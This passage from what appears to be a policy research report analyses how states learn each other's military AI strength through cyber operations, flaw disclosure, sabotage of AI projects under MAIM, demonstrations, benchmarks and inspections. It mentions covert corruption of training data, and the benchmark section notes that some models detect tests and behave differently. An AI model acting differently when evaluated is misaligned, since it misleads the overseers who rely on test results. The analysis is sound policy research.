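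A therefore can't treat the absence of a costly signal as proof that B is weak. A can make feints less common if it can prepare with a smaller loss to itself. If preparation reduced A's payoff by 8 instead of 10, A would prepare whenever it put the chance of a strong B above one fifth, and a strong B would feign weakness a quarter of the time instead of half. In cyber conflict, preparation largely means finding and fixing flaws in one's own systems.

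### What the target can infer

Suppose B attempts an operation against A in one month out of ten. If B is strong, 30 percent of its attempts do damage that A traces to B, 30 percent do damage that A can't trace, A catches 10 percent before they do damage, and 30 percent go unnoticed. If B is weak, the figures are 10, 10, 40 and 40 percent. Suppose also that accidents and other attackers cause unexplained damage in one month out of five.

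| What A sees in a month | Likelihood ratio | A's belief that B is strong, starting from 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Damage that it traces to B | 3 | 75% |
| An attempt by B that it stops | 0.25 | 20% |
| Damage with no known cause | 1.08 | 52% |
| Nothing | 0.99 | just under 50% |

A learns something from an operation only when it can connect the operation to B. It learns almost nothing from damage with no known cause, because most such damage would have happened anyway. B could claim responsibility, but it could make the same claim about any accident even if it were weak.

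Even the first two rows probably overstate what A learns. B may have spent months preparing a successful operation against one particular system, so the success would be weak evidence that B could do the same elsewhere next week. A failed operation may have used only a tool that B could spare. An operation that goes unnoticed can also make the two sides' estimates diverge, since B may learn a lot about A's networks while A learns nothing about B.

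Unnoticed sabotage can also mislead A about its own strength. Vićić, Davis and Mehta (2025), in *Clandestine Distortion and Sanctions*, model such attacks, with the Stuxnet attack on Iran's nuclear programme as their main example. Suppose a sound weapon fails 10 percent of its tests and a badly designed one fails 50 percent. A failure then makes A's odds that the design is bad five times higher. But if A thinks there is an even chance that B is interfering, and interference would make a sound weapon fail half its tests too, a failure multiplies those odds by only about 1.7. If A is certain of interference, it learns nothing about the design from a failure.

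In the model, too, the attacks become less effective as the target comes to expect them. In the extreme case, the attacker gains nothing from them but has to continue, because stopping the attacks would make the target even bolder. An attacker therefore has good reason to hide its general ability to carry out such operations, as well as any particular one, whereas a side trying to prove its strength would want to reveal that ability.

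Erica Borghard and Jacquelyn Schneider, writing in Good Authority, doubt that cyber operations make good signals. The target has to notice the operation, work out who was responsible and understand the message before the crisis moves on. Some analysts think China broke into India's power grid during a border confrontation as a warning, but India seems to have received the message too late. Most operations also do little visible damage, so they require little resolve and are poor evidence of it. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Lost in Cyber Translation?* reaches a similar conclusion about an American operation against North Korea, though it acknowledges that the public may not know all the facts.

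Borghard and Schneider also cite early evidence from war games, in which players often tried to send cyber signals but the intended targets missed them or dismissed them as incidental. *Wargames as Data* (Reddie, Booth and colleagues, 2023) describes two research games on cyber conflict in which the opponent follows a script. Such games can show what players do in a crisis, but not how a live opponent would interpret it. Records of real attacks are incomplete, because the most sophisticated state operations are the most likely to stay secret.

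The arithmetic above also assumes that a cyber advantage can raise B's chance of winning by 30 points. Vićić and colleagues cite studies of the wars in Ukraine and Syria that found little evidence that cyber operations affected results on the battlefield. If the true advantage is nearer 5 points, it is smaller than the 20-point width of the bargaining range, so the two sides could still settle even if A doesn't know about it.

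### Giving up a flaw deliberately

In *Swaggering in Cyberspace*, Neuman and Poznansky (2016) proposed a way around several of these problems. B privately sends A's leaders its demands and the details of a flaw in A's systems that A had not found, without exploiting the flaw. A knows who sent the message, can check that the flaw is real, and can give way without public embarrassment. They argue that A can then be reasonably sure that B's remaining tools are at least as damaging as the one it gave up by revealing the flaw. The sacrifice also shows resolve, because such tools can be expensive to develop.

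The argument fails if a weak B would do the same. A weak B gains 30 by passing for strong, as calculated earlier. If it knows of a single flaw that adds 5 points to its chance of winning, it loses 5 by giving that flaw up, so it would bluff.

B could instead disclose ten flaws, which a weak B that knew of only one or two could not imitate. But A would then repair all ten. Several of B's other tools may rely on the same access, so A's repairs might block those too, a risk that Neuman and Poznansky acknowledge. A also can't tell whether B knows of ten more flaws or has disclosed all it had.

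*Signaling strength with handicaps* (2022) gives some theoretical support to the idea. In its model, a strong state can deliberately make itself less effective in combat and so lower the risk of war without reducing its demands. This works because a strong state fights better under the handicap than a weak state would. Losing one way into A's networks would barely weaken a state that has fifty. Neuman and Poznansky still expect such threats to win only modest concessions, and write that the United States would not give up Hawaii to avoid a blackout.

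### When a model can find new flaws

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, the model that made the discoveries discussed earlier. CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks* reports that the model found and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser without human direction. Anthropic did not release it to the public. IAPS's *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape* describes how Anthropic gave a few major technology companies access under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that defenders could secure their software first.

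If a model can find new flaws on demand, B can replace any flaw it shows, which is the first of Green and Long's conditions. In the example, A's repair cut B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5. If B has a probability *s* of finding an equally good flaw afterwards, its chance of winning averages 0.5 + 0.2*s*. If A knows this, the two sides settle at 50 + 20*s*, and B does better by showing the flaw than by fighting if *s* is above one half.

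The public evidence on Mythos Preview only partly supports this. Epoch AI's June 2026 review, *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?*, distinguishes finding a flaw from *exploit development* (turning a known flaw into a working attack). On an index built from about fifteen tests, mostly of exploit development, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend (plausible range 3 to 13 months).

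Mythos Preview's practical advantage in finding flaws was less clear. Among 21 organisations that used the model, recorded serious flaws were 142 percent above their 2025 level in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Project Glasswing provided up to $100 million in credits for using the model, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same funding. In curl, a heavily audited code library that other AI tools had already searched, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

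*Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, also found that the model improved on earlier ones, especially in simulated multi-stage attacks. The journalist Tom Quinn reported that the institute's tests could not establish whether the model could attack well-defended systems, which matter most between armed forces.

Defenders can use the same models. Suppose B finds 10 useful flaws in A's systems each month, and A's repairs remove 10 percent of B's stock each month. The stock settles at 100 flaws. If AI doubles both rates, the stock still settles at 100, but the average flaw stays open for five months instead of ten. If AI doubles discovery and quadruples repair, the stock falls to 50.

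If A repairs flaws faster, B loses less by giving up a secret one, because A would probably have closed it soon anyway. Faster repair also gives B a reason to use the flaw before A closes it. In the example, a repair that cuts B's chance of winning from 0.7 to 0.5 raises the value of war to A from 20 to 40. This rise equals the bargaining surplus of 20, and by Powell's condition any larger shift would make war certain even if both sides knew everything.

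It is hard to say which rate will rise faster. Epoch AI concluded that if models like Mythos Preview became widely available, defenders would have to repair flaws much faster to avoid a large increase in successful attacks. After a flaw is found, somebody has to write a patch, test it and install it on every affected machine. An armed force that can't take its systems out of service during a war may be slow to do this. Publishing a patch can also reveal the flaw to attackers, so the better they are at developing exploits, the more they gain from any delay in installing it.

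A lead in these models may not last long enough to be worth hiding. On Epoch AI's index, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was two to three months ahead of the trend, so Mythos Preview led GPT-5.5 by only four or five months. Anthropic released a modestly better model, Mythos 5, in June. Allison and Herzog's concern about diffusion matters less when rivals will soon have the same capability anyway, and more when news of a success shows them what to try.

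Giving up a flaw is also a weaker signal when flaws are easy to find. Neuman and Poznansky's argument about resolve depends on the flaw being hard to replace, and a weak B with access to a good model could give one up almost as easily as a strong B could. A would then learn something only from flaws that a good model should have missed.

Suppose A has searched its own systems with the best public model and repaired every flaw it found. A weak B, using the same model, has a 5 percent chance of finding a flaw that A missed. A strong B, using a better model that it has not disclosed, has a 50 percent chance. If B shows A such a flaw, A's odds that B is strong rise tenfold. If those odds were one to three, A becomes 77 percent sure that B is strong, which is enough for A to concede 60 in the original example.

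But B might have got the flaw from a talented human researcher or a spy. If either type of B had a 20 percent chance of that, the likelihood ratio would fall from 10 to 2.5, and A would be only 45 percent sure that B was strong. A second, unrelated flaw would raise this to 68 percent. A would then concede, but B would have given up two of its best flaws to show that it had a better model.

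## What would an attempt to sabotage an AI project reveal?

B's AI depends on data centres, chips and staff that A might be able to reach, so A could attack the project instead of waiting to face its products in a war. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that the threat of such attacks could keep any state from racing for dominance. It calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side could still destroy the other after being struck first.

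MAIM relies on prevention rather than the threat of retaliation used in nuclear deterrence. If B tries to build superintelligence alone, A disables the project before B can finish it. A needs no promise from B about how B would use its new power, so the threat avoids the commitment problem of a rising power.

Hendrycks and his co-authors describe a ladder of attacks. A would begin by spying on the project's staff. It might then secretly corrupt training data, make chips fail more often or steal the model. If that did not work, A could openly attack a data centre's cooling or power supply, and then use missiles. At the top of the ladder, A would threaten things unrelated to AI.

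For the threat to work, A has to recognise in time whether a project is dangerous or just a data centre that runs chatbots. B has to believe A is able and willing to act. Both must understand each attack the same way, or B might mistake an attempt to slow a training run for the start of a war. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore want states to discuss the ladder openly and allow inspections, perhaps by AI systems that report only whether a site complies with the rules.

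### What one attempt would teach the attacker

Suppose A tries to tamper with B's project, and the attempt succeeds 60 percent of the time if B's security is weak and 20 percent if it is strong. A thinks the project is equally likely to be advanced or at an early stage. Security is strong at 70 percent of advanced projects and 40 percent of early ones. B's armed forces have strong AI 60 percent of the time if the project is advanced and 40 percent if it is at an early stage.

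| What A believes | Before the attempt | After a success | After a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| B's security is weak | 45% | 71% | 29% |
| B's project is advanced | 50% | 42% | 55% |
| B's military AI is strong | 50% | 48% | 51% |

By trying to sabotage B's AI project, A learns a lot about B's security, a little about the project and almost nothing about how B's AI would perform in war. The attempt tests B's passwords, suppliers and guards, but B's strength in battle depends on what its armed forces have built from the project's models. If A also reads the project's files, it could learn much more about the project's progress, but it would still have to guess how well the resulting weapons work.

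If A uses AI agents to break in, the attempt may reveal more about A's AI than about B's. B would see some of what A's agents can do, whereas A might learn only that B's security had a gap.

### Successful sabotage

Suppose a third of large training runs go badly without sabotage, and A's tampering always spoils a run if it takes hold. A thinks its tampering had a 50 percent chance of taking hold. After learning that the run went badly, A raises that estimate to 75 percent. B, which had put the chance of sabotage at only 10 percent, raises its estimate to 25 percent and will probably look for a mistake by its own engineers. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that training runs are unpredictable enough to hide sabotage. That unpredictability also makes it hard for the attacker to tell whether the attack worked.

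Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is a precedent for covert sabotage. It changed the speed of centrifuges at Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz while showing the operators normal readings. A Belarusian security firm identified the worm in June 2010, and researchers later traced an early version to at least 2007. For much of that time Iran had no reason to blame the damage on an attacker, so it could not learn anything about the attacker from it.

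The discovery of Stuxnet showed Iran that outsiders could reach machines with no connection to the internet, but it left unclear how much the attack had achieved. Iran removed about 1,000 centrifuges in late 2009 or early 2010, but that type often broke down without sabotage, and the country's total output of enriched uranium kept rising. Estimates of the delay to Iran's nuclear program range from almost nothing to about two years. The effect of sabotage on an AI project would probably be harder to measure, since inspectors could at least count the centrifuges Iran removed.

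### Failed sabotage

If B catches the attempt, it learns that A fears the project enough to take a risk, which is evidence about A's resolve. It also learns one of A's methods, though perhaps only one that A could spare.

A failed attempt can make A more alarmed and B more confident. In the example, A's estimate of the chance that the project is advanced rises from 50 to 55 percent, because advanced projects are better guarded. A also trusts secret methods less and may consider a missile strike. If B concludes that A can't do the project much harm, it may speed up just as A is considering escalation.

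### One intrusion, two conclusions

In October 2026 the security startup Cathedral said its AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's sales, personnel and IT systems in under 12 hours (Chowdhary, 2026, *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*). Cathedral was working under Anthropic's bug bounty programme, which pays outsiders for finding security flaws. It was not trying to damage anything, so the intrusion corresponds to the bottom of the ladder.

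Cathedral and Anthropic agreed that Cathedral had breached Anthropic's systems, but they drew different conclusions. Ifeng's *AI Startup Cathedral, Founded by Former DOGE Members, Says It Breached Anthropic's Internal Systems Within 12 Hours* (2026) summarises a draft report by Cathedral that The Washington Post had reviewed. Cathedral's agents exploited flaws in commercial software that Anthropic and other companies use for office work, and reached meeting notes, salary details and Slack conversations about advanced AI models. Cathedral concluded that ordinary business software could endanger even the most advanced organisations, and that defences lagged far behind new methods of attack.

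Anthropic replied that Cathedral had spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, and had turned to the commercial tools only after failing. It said the intruders had not touched model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), its AI systems' code or customers' conversations with its models. Its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and Anthropic cut off access the same day. It accused Cathedral of exaggerating the danger to national security.

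The two accounts are compatible because Anthropic's own software passed a test and its suppliers' software failed one. Each company stressed the result that suited it. Cathedral sells AI security tools, and Anthropic needs its customers' trust. Alex Stamos, security chief of the AI company Cognition, reviewed the report at the newspaper's request. He thought the researchers had found a serious problem and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better.

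The companies also disagreed about the facts. Ifeng reports that Anthropic accused Cathedral of not disclosing everything it had done inside the systems. Cathedral said it had kept its access to data to a minimum. If a company can't get a full account from an intruder it invited, a state is unlikely to get one from a hostile intelligence service. A state would also be less likely than a company to let an outsider like Stamos examine the evidence.

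The Slack conversations would have been the most valuable find for a rival state, because they might show how far a project had come. Hendrycks and colleagues wrote in 2025 that a single unknown flaw in Slack or the iPhone would be enough to spy on most AI companies. But altering a training run takes more than reading messages, and by Anthropic's account, Cathedral never reached the systems it would have needed to do that.

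### When better sabotage backfires

Sabotage can sometimes prevent a war. In the ten-year example, A attacked because B's chance of winning was about to rise from 0.4 to 0.7. War now was worth 50 to A, while A could expect only 47 from peace. If sabotage held the rise to 0.65, A could expect 51.5 from peace, so it would choose peace if the sabotage cost less than 1.5. Schram (2020), in *When Deterrence Fails*, calls such limited attacks "hassling" and compares them to a steam valve. But he also shows that a state can end up worse off when it gets better at hassling.

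In his model, B decides how much to invest in its future strength, without knowing exactly how good A is at sabotage. A sees the investment and can go to war at once, accept it, or sabotage it and then settle. Let *t* be the amount B's investment would add to its chance of winning, and *h* the amount A's sabotage takes away. The sabotage costs A *h*²/*F*, where *F* is larger the better A is at it. Sabotage therefore gets more expensive as A does more of it, and A's best choice is *h* = *F*/2. A prefers this to an immediate war as long as *t* is no more than

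*w*~A~ + *w*~B~ + *F*/4,

where *w*~A~ and *w*~B~ are the two sides' costs of war as shares of the prize. The better A is at sabotage, the further B can go before A would rather fight.

In one of Schram's examples, a war today over a prize worth 100 would cost A 10 and B 40, and B would have an even chance of winning. B thinks there is an 80% chance that A is a skilled saboteur and a 20% chance that it is an unskilled one. A then publicly improves its methods, which helps it much more if it is skilled.

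| | Before A improves | After A improves |
|---|---|---|
| Largest investment an unskilled A would tolerate | 62.5 | 65 |
| Largest investment a skilled A would tolerate | 67.5 | 82.5 |
| B's choice | 62.5 | 82.5 |
| Chance of war | 0% | 20% |
| Value to a skilled A | 45 | 40 |
| Value to an unskilled A | 40 | 40 |
| Value to B, on average | 39.5 | 24 |

(The investments are in percentage points. B invests more than it would need for certain victory because it expects A to undo part of the gain.)

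Before the improvement, B could gain only five points by going beyond what an unskilled A would tolerate, which is not worth a one in five chance of war. Afterwards it can gain 17.5 points, so it takes the risk. Both B and a skilled A end up with less than before.

Better sabotage can also hurt A without causing a war. B limits its investment partly because A might be a poor saboteur who would have to fight. If better sabotage makes a poor saboteur almost as good as a skilled one, B has less reason to limit its investment. In another of Schram's examples, B raises its investment from 62.5 to 70 points, and the value to a skilled A falls from 52.5 to 47.5. He proves that, in his model, better sabotage can hurt A only by emboldening B in this way or by making A more predictable.

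This is awkward for MAIM, because Hendrycks and colleagues urge states to develop more ways to sabotage AI projects with cyberattacks, so that they can avoid using missiles. B might then race harder because it expects a cyberattack instead of a war. But Schram notes that B might not start a project if A could wreck any project at almost no cost. His model also assumes that A can see how much B is investing, which is doubtful for AI.

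Schram's main case is Iraq. In December 1998 the United States bombed Iraqi weapons facilities for four days after Saddam Hussein obstructed United Nations inspectors. Saddam kept inspectors out for years afterwards. He later told an American interrogator that Iraq could have absorbed another such strike, and that he worried more about inspectors exposing Iraq's weaknesses to Iran. In 2003 the United States invaded. Schram argues that American skill at limited strikes encouraged Saddam to gamble, though he accepts that nobody can know what Saddam would have done if the United States had lacked that skill.

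### Can A see what it would be attacking?

The Iraqi weapons programme that worried the United States turned out to be very limited. A state that relies on sabotage to stop dangerous AI projects could make a similar mistake. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that the United States and China can't follow each other's progress well enough for MAIM to be stable.

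Progress depends partly on new algorithms, which satellite images of data centres can't show. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that needed far less computing power than they had expected. A breakthrough might also happen too quickly for spies to report it, or in any of many laboratories. Spying can add to the tension, because information about a rival's progress may also help the spy's own side catch up.

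Even fairly good intelligence would produce many false alarms. Suppose that 5 percent of large AI projects are dangerous, and that A's analysts flag 80 percent of the dangerous projects and 10 percent of the harmless ones. Only about 30 percent of the flagged projects would be dangerous. A would still attack a flagged project if it thought missing a dangerous one was at least 2.4 times as bad as attacking a harmless one. If A believes its survival is at stake, it will attack even though the project is probably harmless.

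B also has reason to mislead A. Suppose A reads internal messages complaining that B's project is far behind. Such messages appear in 80 percent of early projects and 20 percent of advanced ones, so A's estimate of the chance that the project is advanced falls from 50 to 20 percent. If advanced projects plant such messages half the time, the estimate falls only to 43 percent.

In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, Wildeford and Delaney add that a state moving towards superintelligence in small steps may never cross a clear line. They also doubt that sabotage would stop a determined state, which could rebuild a data centre or move its training elsewhere.

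Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) answer the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They argue that poor visibility is a danger of any race for superintelligence, with or without MAIM, and that inspections would reduce that danger. They propose a line at "intelligence recursion", meaning AI research that AI systems carry out with no human involvement. They say most projections have recursion taking months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to act. They also think the line doesn't have to be exact. American generals have never said precisely which cyberattacks would bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested them by taking down the power grid.

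They are right that states would spy on and fear each other's projects anyway. This is a good argument for inspections, but an attack based on poor information is still just as likely to be a mistake. The reply about timing depends on a forecast. If a laboratory hands its research over to AI gradually, A may also struggle to tell when the months began.

Hendrycks and Khoja also argue that A does not need B to know who sabotaged its project, because the risk of sabotage makes the project less attractive whoever is responsible. They add that if other communication fails, early attacks can show B that it has crossed a line. The first claim is plausible but hard to combine with the second, because if B doesn't know who attacked it, the attack is a poor signal, like most cyber operations.

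### The price of an attempt

A cyberattack on an AI project might kill nobody and cost far less than the war with Iran, at least if the other side did not respond. Wildeford and Delaney note that in 2018 the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A state that takes such a warning seriously might prefer the risk of domination to the risk of nuclear war, and then its threat of sabotage would not be credible. A missile strike on a data centre would be more dangerous still, even if states built data centres far from cities, as Hendrycks and colleagues advise.

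The threat may also fail to deter. Hendrycks and Khoja report that analysts at RAND, an American research organisation, argued that a state loses its project whether it gives in or is attacked, so it might as well continue and hope to escape attack. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that the state would still have to spend heavily on protection, which would slow it down. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as a normal one, and that the whole project could cost several hundred billion dollars.

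Hendrycks and Khoja add that if B protects its project heavily despite warnings and smaller attacks, others can be confident that its intentions are hostile. But a state that has just been attacked has good reason to protect itself whatever it intends. Suppose that without an attack, 90 percent of states seeking dominance would harden their data centres, and 30 percent of other states would too. Hardening would then triple the odds that B was seeking dominance. If an attack raised the figures to 95 and 85 percent, hardening would multiply the odds by only about 1.1.

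B may also respond by hiding its progress, which Wildeford and Delaney describe as one alternative to accepting MAIM. In the false-alarm example, suppose B's secrecy means that A's analysts catch only 50 percent of dangerous projects and wrongly flag 20 percent of harmless ones. The share of flagged projects that are dangerous then falls from 30 to 12 percent, so the next project A attacked would be even more likely to be harmless. A would have learned something about B's security from the first attack, but B would now improve that security.

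## Could capability be revealed without fighting, and would that bring peace?

B could show A what its AI can do without waiting for a war or an act of sabotage to test it. It could stage a demonstration, hold an exercise, publish test scores, give its models to an independent tester or let inspectors in. These all cost much less than a battle, but they also give B more control over what A sees.

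| Method | What A can learn | Who could distort it | What B gives away |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staged demonstration | Whether the system can do a task at least once | B, by choosing an easy task or faking the result | The system's existence and some of its performance |
| Military exercise | Whether B's forces can use the system alongside other weapons | B, by scripting the exercise or leaving out its best systems | Tactics, and the radio and radar signals its forces send |
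| Published benchmark | How a model compares with others on fixed questions | The developer, by picking favourable tests or training on the questions | Very little |
| Third-party test | How a model handles questions B has not seen | B, by submitting a different model from the one its forces use; the tester, by favouring one side | Access to the model, and any weaknesses the tester finds |
| Inspection | What B has built and where it runs | B, by hiding sites; A, by sending spies as inspectors | Locations, designs and weaknesses that A could attack |

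### Choosing what to show

A secret weapon can't deter anyone. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program." The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a largely automatic system for nuclear retaliation, and kept it secret for some time. A rival that does not know about such systems may be too confident of winning.

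Mahnken, who heads a defence research institute in Washington, advises governments to ask how much the rival cares about a capability, how its bureaucracy would react, how quickly and at what expense it could counter the capability, and how soon they themselves could move on to the next one. Green and Long's conditions for revealing a secret are similar. The last consideration favours revealing AI, because developers replace their models within months and B loses little by showing one it is about to retire. But A then learns little about its replacement.

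Mahnken suggests using disclosure to mislead rivals as well as to inform them, by hinting at weapons that may not exist and by revealing abandoned projects so that a rival wastes money countering them. The Soviet air force set a precedent in 1955, when it flew its few Bison bombers over a parade in a way that made the fleet look much larger.

If A knows that B might do this, it should discount what it sees. Suppose a strong B would stage an impressive demonstration 80 percent of the time, and a weak B could fake one 10 percent of the time. A demonstration then raises A's estimate of the chance that B is strong from 25 to 73 percent. If a weak B could fake one 40 percent of the time, the estimate rises only to 40 percent, and in the single-offer example A would still offer 30. B could make its demonstration more convincing by letting A choose the task on the day.

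A demonstration also does not show whether soldiers can use the weapon. In the 1860s the French army developed the *mitrailleuse*, an early machine gun, in such secrecy that the army had little chance to work out how to use it. The gun made little difference in the war with Prussia. An exercise would have exposed this problem. Even so, Mahnken thinks a weapon's effectiveness is unclear until a state first uses it in battle.

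Peaceful displays have one advantage over combat, because they leave no wreckage for the enemy to study. According to Russian press reports that Mahnken cites, Russia obtained two American Tomahawk cruise missiles used in Syria and planned to use them to develop electronic defences. A drone that crashes in enemy territory might similarly expose the AI model that steers it.

### Revealing a weapon during a crisis

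Mahnken favors revealing capabilities in peacetime. In a crisis, he argues, confusion makes it hard to communicate the message, and a new weapon is unlikely to outweigh the political reasons for the conflict. Jensen, Atalan and Mutlu are more optimistic in *Competition in the Shadow of Technology*. For the think tank CSIS, they modeled a crisis between two great powers and found three situations in which it makes sense to reveal a secret weapon.

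A state that is much stronger than its rival realises can reveal a secret weapon instead of sending ships and bombers, provided the rival's intelligence services notice the weapon and understand what it means. When the two sides are about equally strong but one is gambling, perhaps because its leaders think they are losing ground, the defender can reveal a weapon to make the gamble look worse. For example, if China surrounded Taiwan with ships and aircraft, the United States might demonstrate a secret weapon and send a smaller force than it otherwise would.

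In the last situation, a state's weapons have performed badly in another war, so rivals think less of its forces. Jensen and colleagues therefore expect Russia to show off new weapons more often than the United States in the coming years. But Russia would have reason to show off new weapons whether or not they worked. If a weak state is as likely as a strong one to stage a display after a setback, the likelihood ratio is 1 and the rival learns nothing from the display.

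Jensen and colleagues also warn that revealing a weapon can cause escalation or give the rival time to find a countermeasure. AI is also harder to demonstrate than a missile. If China tests a hypersonic missile, other countries can measure its speed with their own radar. They have no such instrument for software and can observe only what it does through other equipment, so they cannot separate the AI's contribution from everything else, just as outsiders could not in the war with Iran.

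### Why test scores are weak evidence about war

Benchmarks might isolate the AI's performance, but CSIS's *The Pentagon’s AI Problem Isn’t Algorithms, It’s Evaluation* points out that most use clean data, clear tasks and easily measured success. In war the data are incomplete and the enemy tries to deceive the system. Studies of benchmarks for language models grew from 54 in 2022 to 8,208 in 2025, but only about 2 percent concerned defence, and most of those dealt with cyberattacks or biosecurity. Governments therefore have few public tests of how well AI picks targets, moves supplies or helps a commander plan. Even with better tests, they would face Goldstein's problem of estimating the chance of victory from a score.

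CSIS recommends *uplift studies*, in which people do the same task with and without AI, ideally under the confusion and disruption of a real operation. If planners succeed in 80 of 100 simulated strikes without the AI and 90 with it, B has a direct estimate of what the AI adds. Outsiders did not get such an estimate from 13,000 real strikes on Iran. But the simulated enemy is only B's guess about how A would fight, so A might reasonably conclude that its own forces would do better than the simulated ones.

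Developers also keep some models unreleased, as Anthropic did with Mythos Preview. An armed force may have another version, trained on secret data. Published scores therefore set only a lower limit on B's capability. A can't be sure from them that B is weak, and B can't use them to prove an advantage that comes from an unreleased model.

Some models also show signs of detecting when they are being tested, and may behave differently as a result. Suppose a model makes serious errors in 2 percent of tests and 15 percent of real operations. With 10,000 test questions, B could measure the test error rate to within about 0.3 percentage points but would not learn the rate in real operations. B might then overrate its own forces. If A saw the same results and believed them, the two governments could still settle, because they would share the same mistaken estimate of B's forces.

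A third-party tester can keep its questions secret, but it also needs to know that the model it tests is the one B's forces use. It could record a digital fingerprint of the model's weights, and an inspector could then look for the same fingerprint on the forces' computers. But B would have to let the inspector into its military networks, which would give away much more than a published score and might show A where to attack them.

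### Can any procedure guarantee peace?

If nobody can verify B's strength, better diplomacy may not be enough to guarantee peace. In the study mentioned earlier, Fey and Ramsay covered all possible negotiating procedures by using a result called the *revelation principle*. However rational players would behave under a given procedure, a simple procedure can produce the same outcome. In it, each side privately reports its type to a referee who follows fixed rules, and neither side gains by lying. So if no referee of this kind can guarantee peace, no other procedure can.

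In the original example, war is worth 30 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one. Suppose a referee sets B's share based on B's report of its strength, under rules that never lead to war. Both types of B will report whichever strength gets the larger share, so the referee has to give them the same share. A strong B will fight unless that share is at least 60, which leaves A with at most 40. As before, A would rather fight than accept this if it puts the chance that B is weak above two thirds. In that case, no procedure is sure to avoid war, however long the talks or skilful the mediator.

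In the general version, where both sides may have private information about their strength, some procedure guarantees peace if and only if the combined costs of war, as a share of the prize, are at least a threshold, *c̄*. When only B has private information, *c̄* is A's average chance of winning minus its chance against the strongest B. In the example, *c̄* is 0.3*q*, where *q* is A's belief that B is weak, and the combined costs are 0.2. The economists Helmut Bester and Karl Wärneryd had similarly shown in 2006 that if two sides are unsure of each other's strength and fighting destroys little enough, every agreement must leave some chance of conflict.

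The result applies only when the uncertainty is about strength (the case of interdependent values). If A knows B's chance of winning and is unsure only of B's costs, an arbitrator can propose dividing the prize according to each side's chance of winning. Both sides then do better than they would by fighting, whatever their costs. The result also assumes that either side can reject a deal and go to war, and that no outsider adds to the prize. If A thinks there is a 75 percent chance that B is weak, A needs 42.5 to stay at peace and a strong B needs 60, which together exceed the prize of 100 by 2.5. A third country could guarantee peace by adding the missing 2.5.

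War may be unlikely even where no procedure can guarantee peace. But Fey and Ramsay also proved that a strong B can expect more than a weak one only if there is some risk of war. So a government that tries to get better terms only by making claims about its military AI has to accept some risk of war.

Verification could get around this result, because Fey and Ramsay's proof assumes that B can claim to be strong but cannot prove it. If a reliable inspector could establish B's type, A would offer 30 to a weak B and 60 to a strong one, and neither would fight. Suppose that 70 percent of strong states would admit the inspector, while the rest would refuse in order to protect their secrets, and that weak states would always refuse. If A initially believes there is a 25 percent chance that B is strong, a refusal lowers that to 9 percent. A then offers 30 to any B that refuses, and war happens only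 if that B is strong. The chance of war is therefore 7.5 percent, compared with 25 percent without inspections.

But in the single-offer example, a strong B gets 60 whether it fights or admits the inspector, so it has no reason to risk its secrets. A gains 20 by avoiding the war, so it could promise B 65 for admitting the inspector. But once A knew what B had, it would have no reason to give B more than 60. A could also use what the inspector found to prepare its defences.

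### When a test brings war closer

An inspector who is usually right can make peace harder to guarantee. Suppose A thinks there is a 60 percent chance that B is weak. War is then worth 38 to A, so a mediator could guarantee peace by proposing 60 for B and 40 for A. Now suppose an inspector examines B and reports its type correctly 80 percent of the time. If the inspector reports that B is weak, A's estimate rises to 86 percent and war becomes worth about 46 to A, so A would reject the mediator's proposal. No other procedure could guarantee peace either. Before the inspection, A would put the chance of such a report at 56 percent. A perfect inspection would have allowed a settlement whatever it found.

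In this case A demands more because the news is good for it. Fey found that bad news can also raise the risk of war, as described earlier for skirmishes, and he notes that exercises or spies can provide such signals. In his main example, a single signal, good or bad, reduces the variance of A's beliefs by a third, so the risk of war can rise even as A's uncertainty falls.

The effect can also occur after several signals. In Fey's model, if the combined costs of war are 10 and the prize is worth 100, the risk of war is 90 percent without any signals and 95 percent after A receives five pieces of bad news in a row. A has a one in six chance of receiving that run.

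To check whether a weak B would settle before a test exposes it, Fey added an offer from A before the signal arrives. Fey found that every type of B refuses this offer, so the extra round of bargaining does not change the outcome. A knows that only the weakest types would want to settle early, so it makes a first offer that is too low even for them.

### Secret tests of one's own strength

B may not know how good its AI is either. It could find out through a secret exercise or an uplift study, but then it would know something that A does not. *Learning When to Fight* (Gibilisco, Hirsch and Minowa, 2026) models a state that can spend resources to learn its own strength before it receives an offer. The other side can't see whether it has done so. The paper's real example is Russia's 1999 Zapad exercises, which served partly to assess how aggressive Russian foreign policy should be.

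Suppose B's chance of winning could be anything from 0.4 to 0.7, with all values equally likely, and neither side knows the true value. War costs each side 10, so fighting is worth between 30 and 60 to B, and 45 on average. If B cannot test itself, A offers 45, B accepts, and there is no war.

But an offer of 45 also gives B the strongest reason to test. Half the time, B would discover that war was worth more than 45 to it, by 7.5 on average, so the test is worth 3.75. If A assumes that B has tested itself, its best offer is 50. B would then fight after only a third of the possible results, gaining 5 on average, so the test is worth 1.67.

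If the test costs between 1.67 and 3.75, the solution is for B to test some of the time and for A to offer between 45 and 50. If A expected no test, it would offer 45 and B would want to test, but if A expected a test, it would offer 50 and the test would not be worth its cost to B.

| Cost of the test to B | Chance that B tests | A's offer | Chance of war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 50 | 33% |
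| 2 | 97% | 49.0 | 35% |
| 3 | 90% | 46.6 | 40% |
| 3.7 | 86% | 45.1 | 43% |
| 4 | 0% | 45 | 0% |

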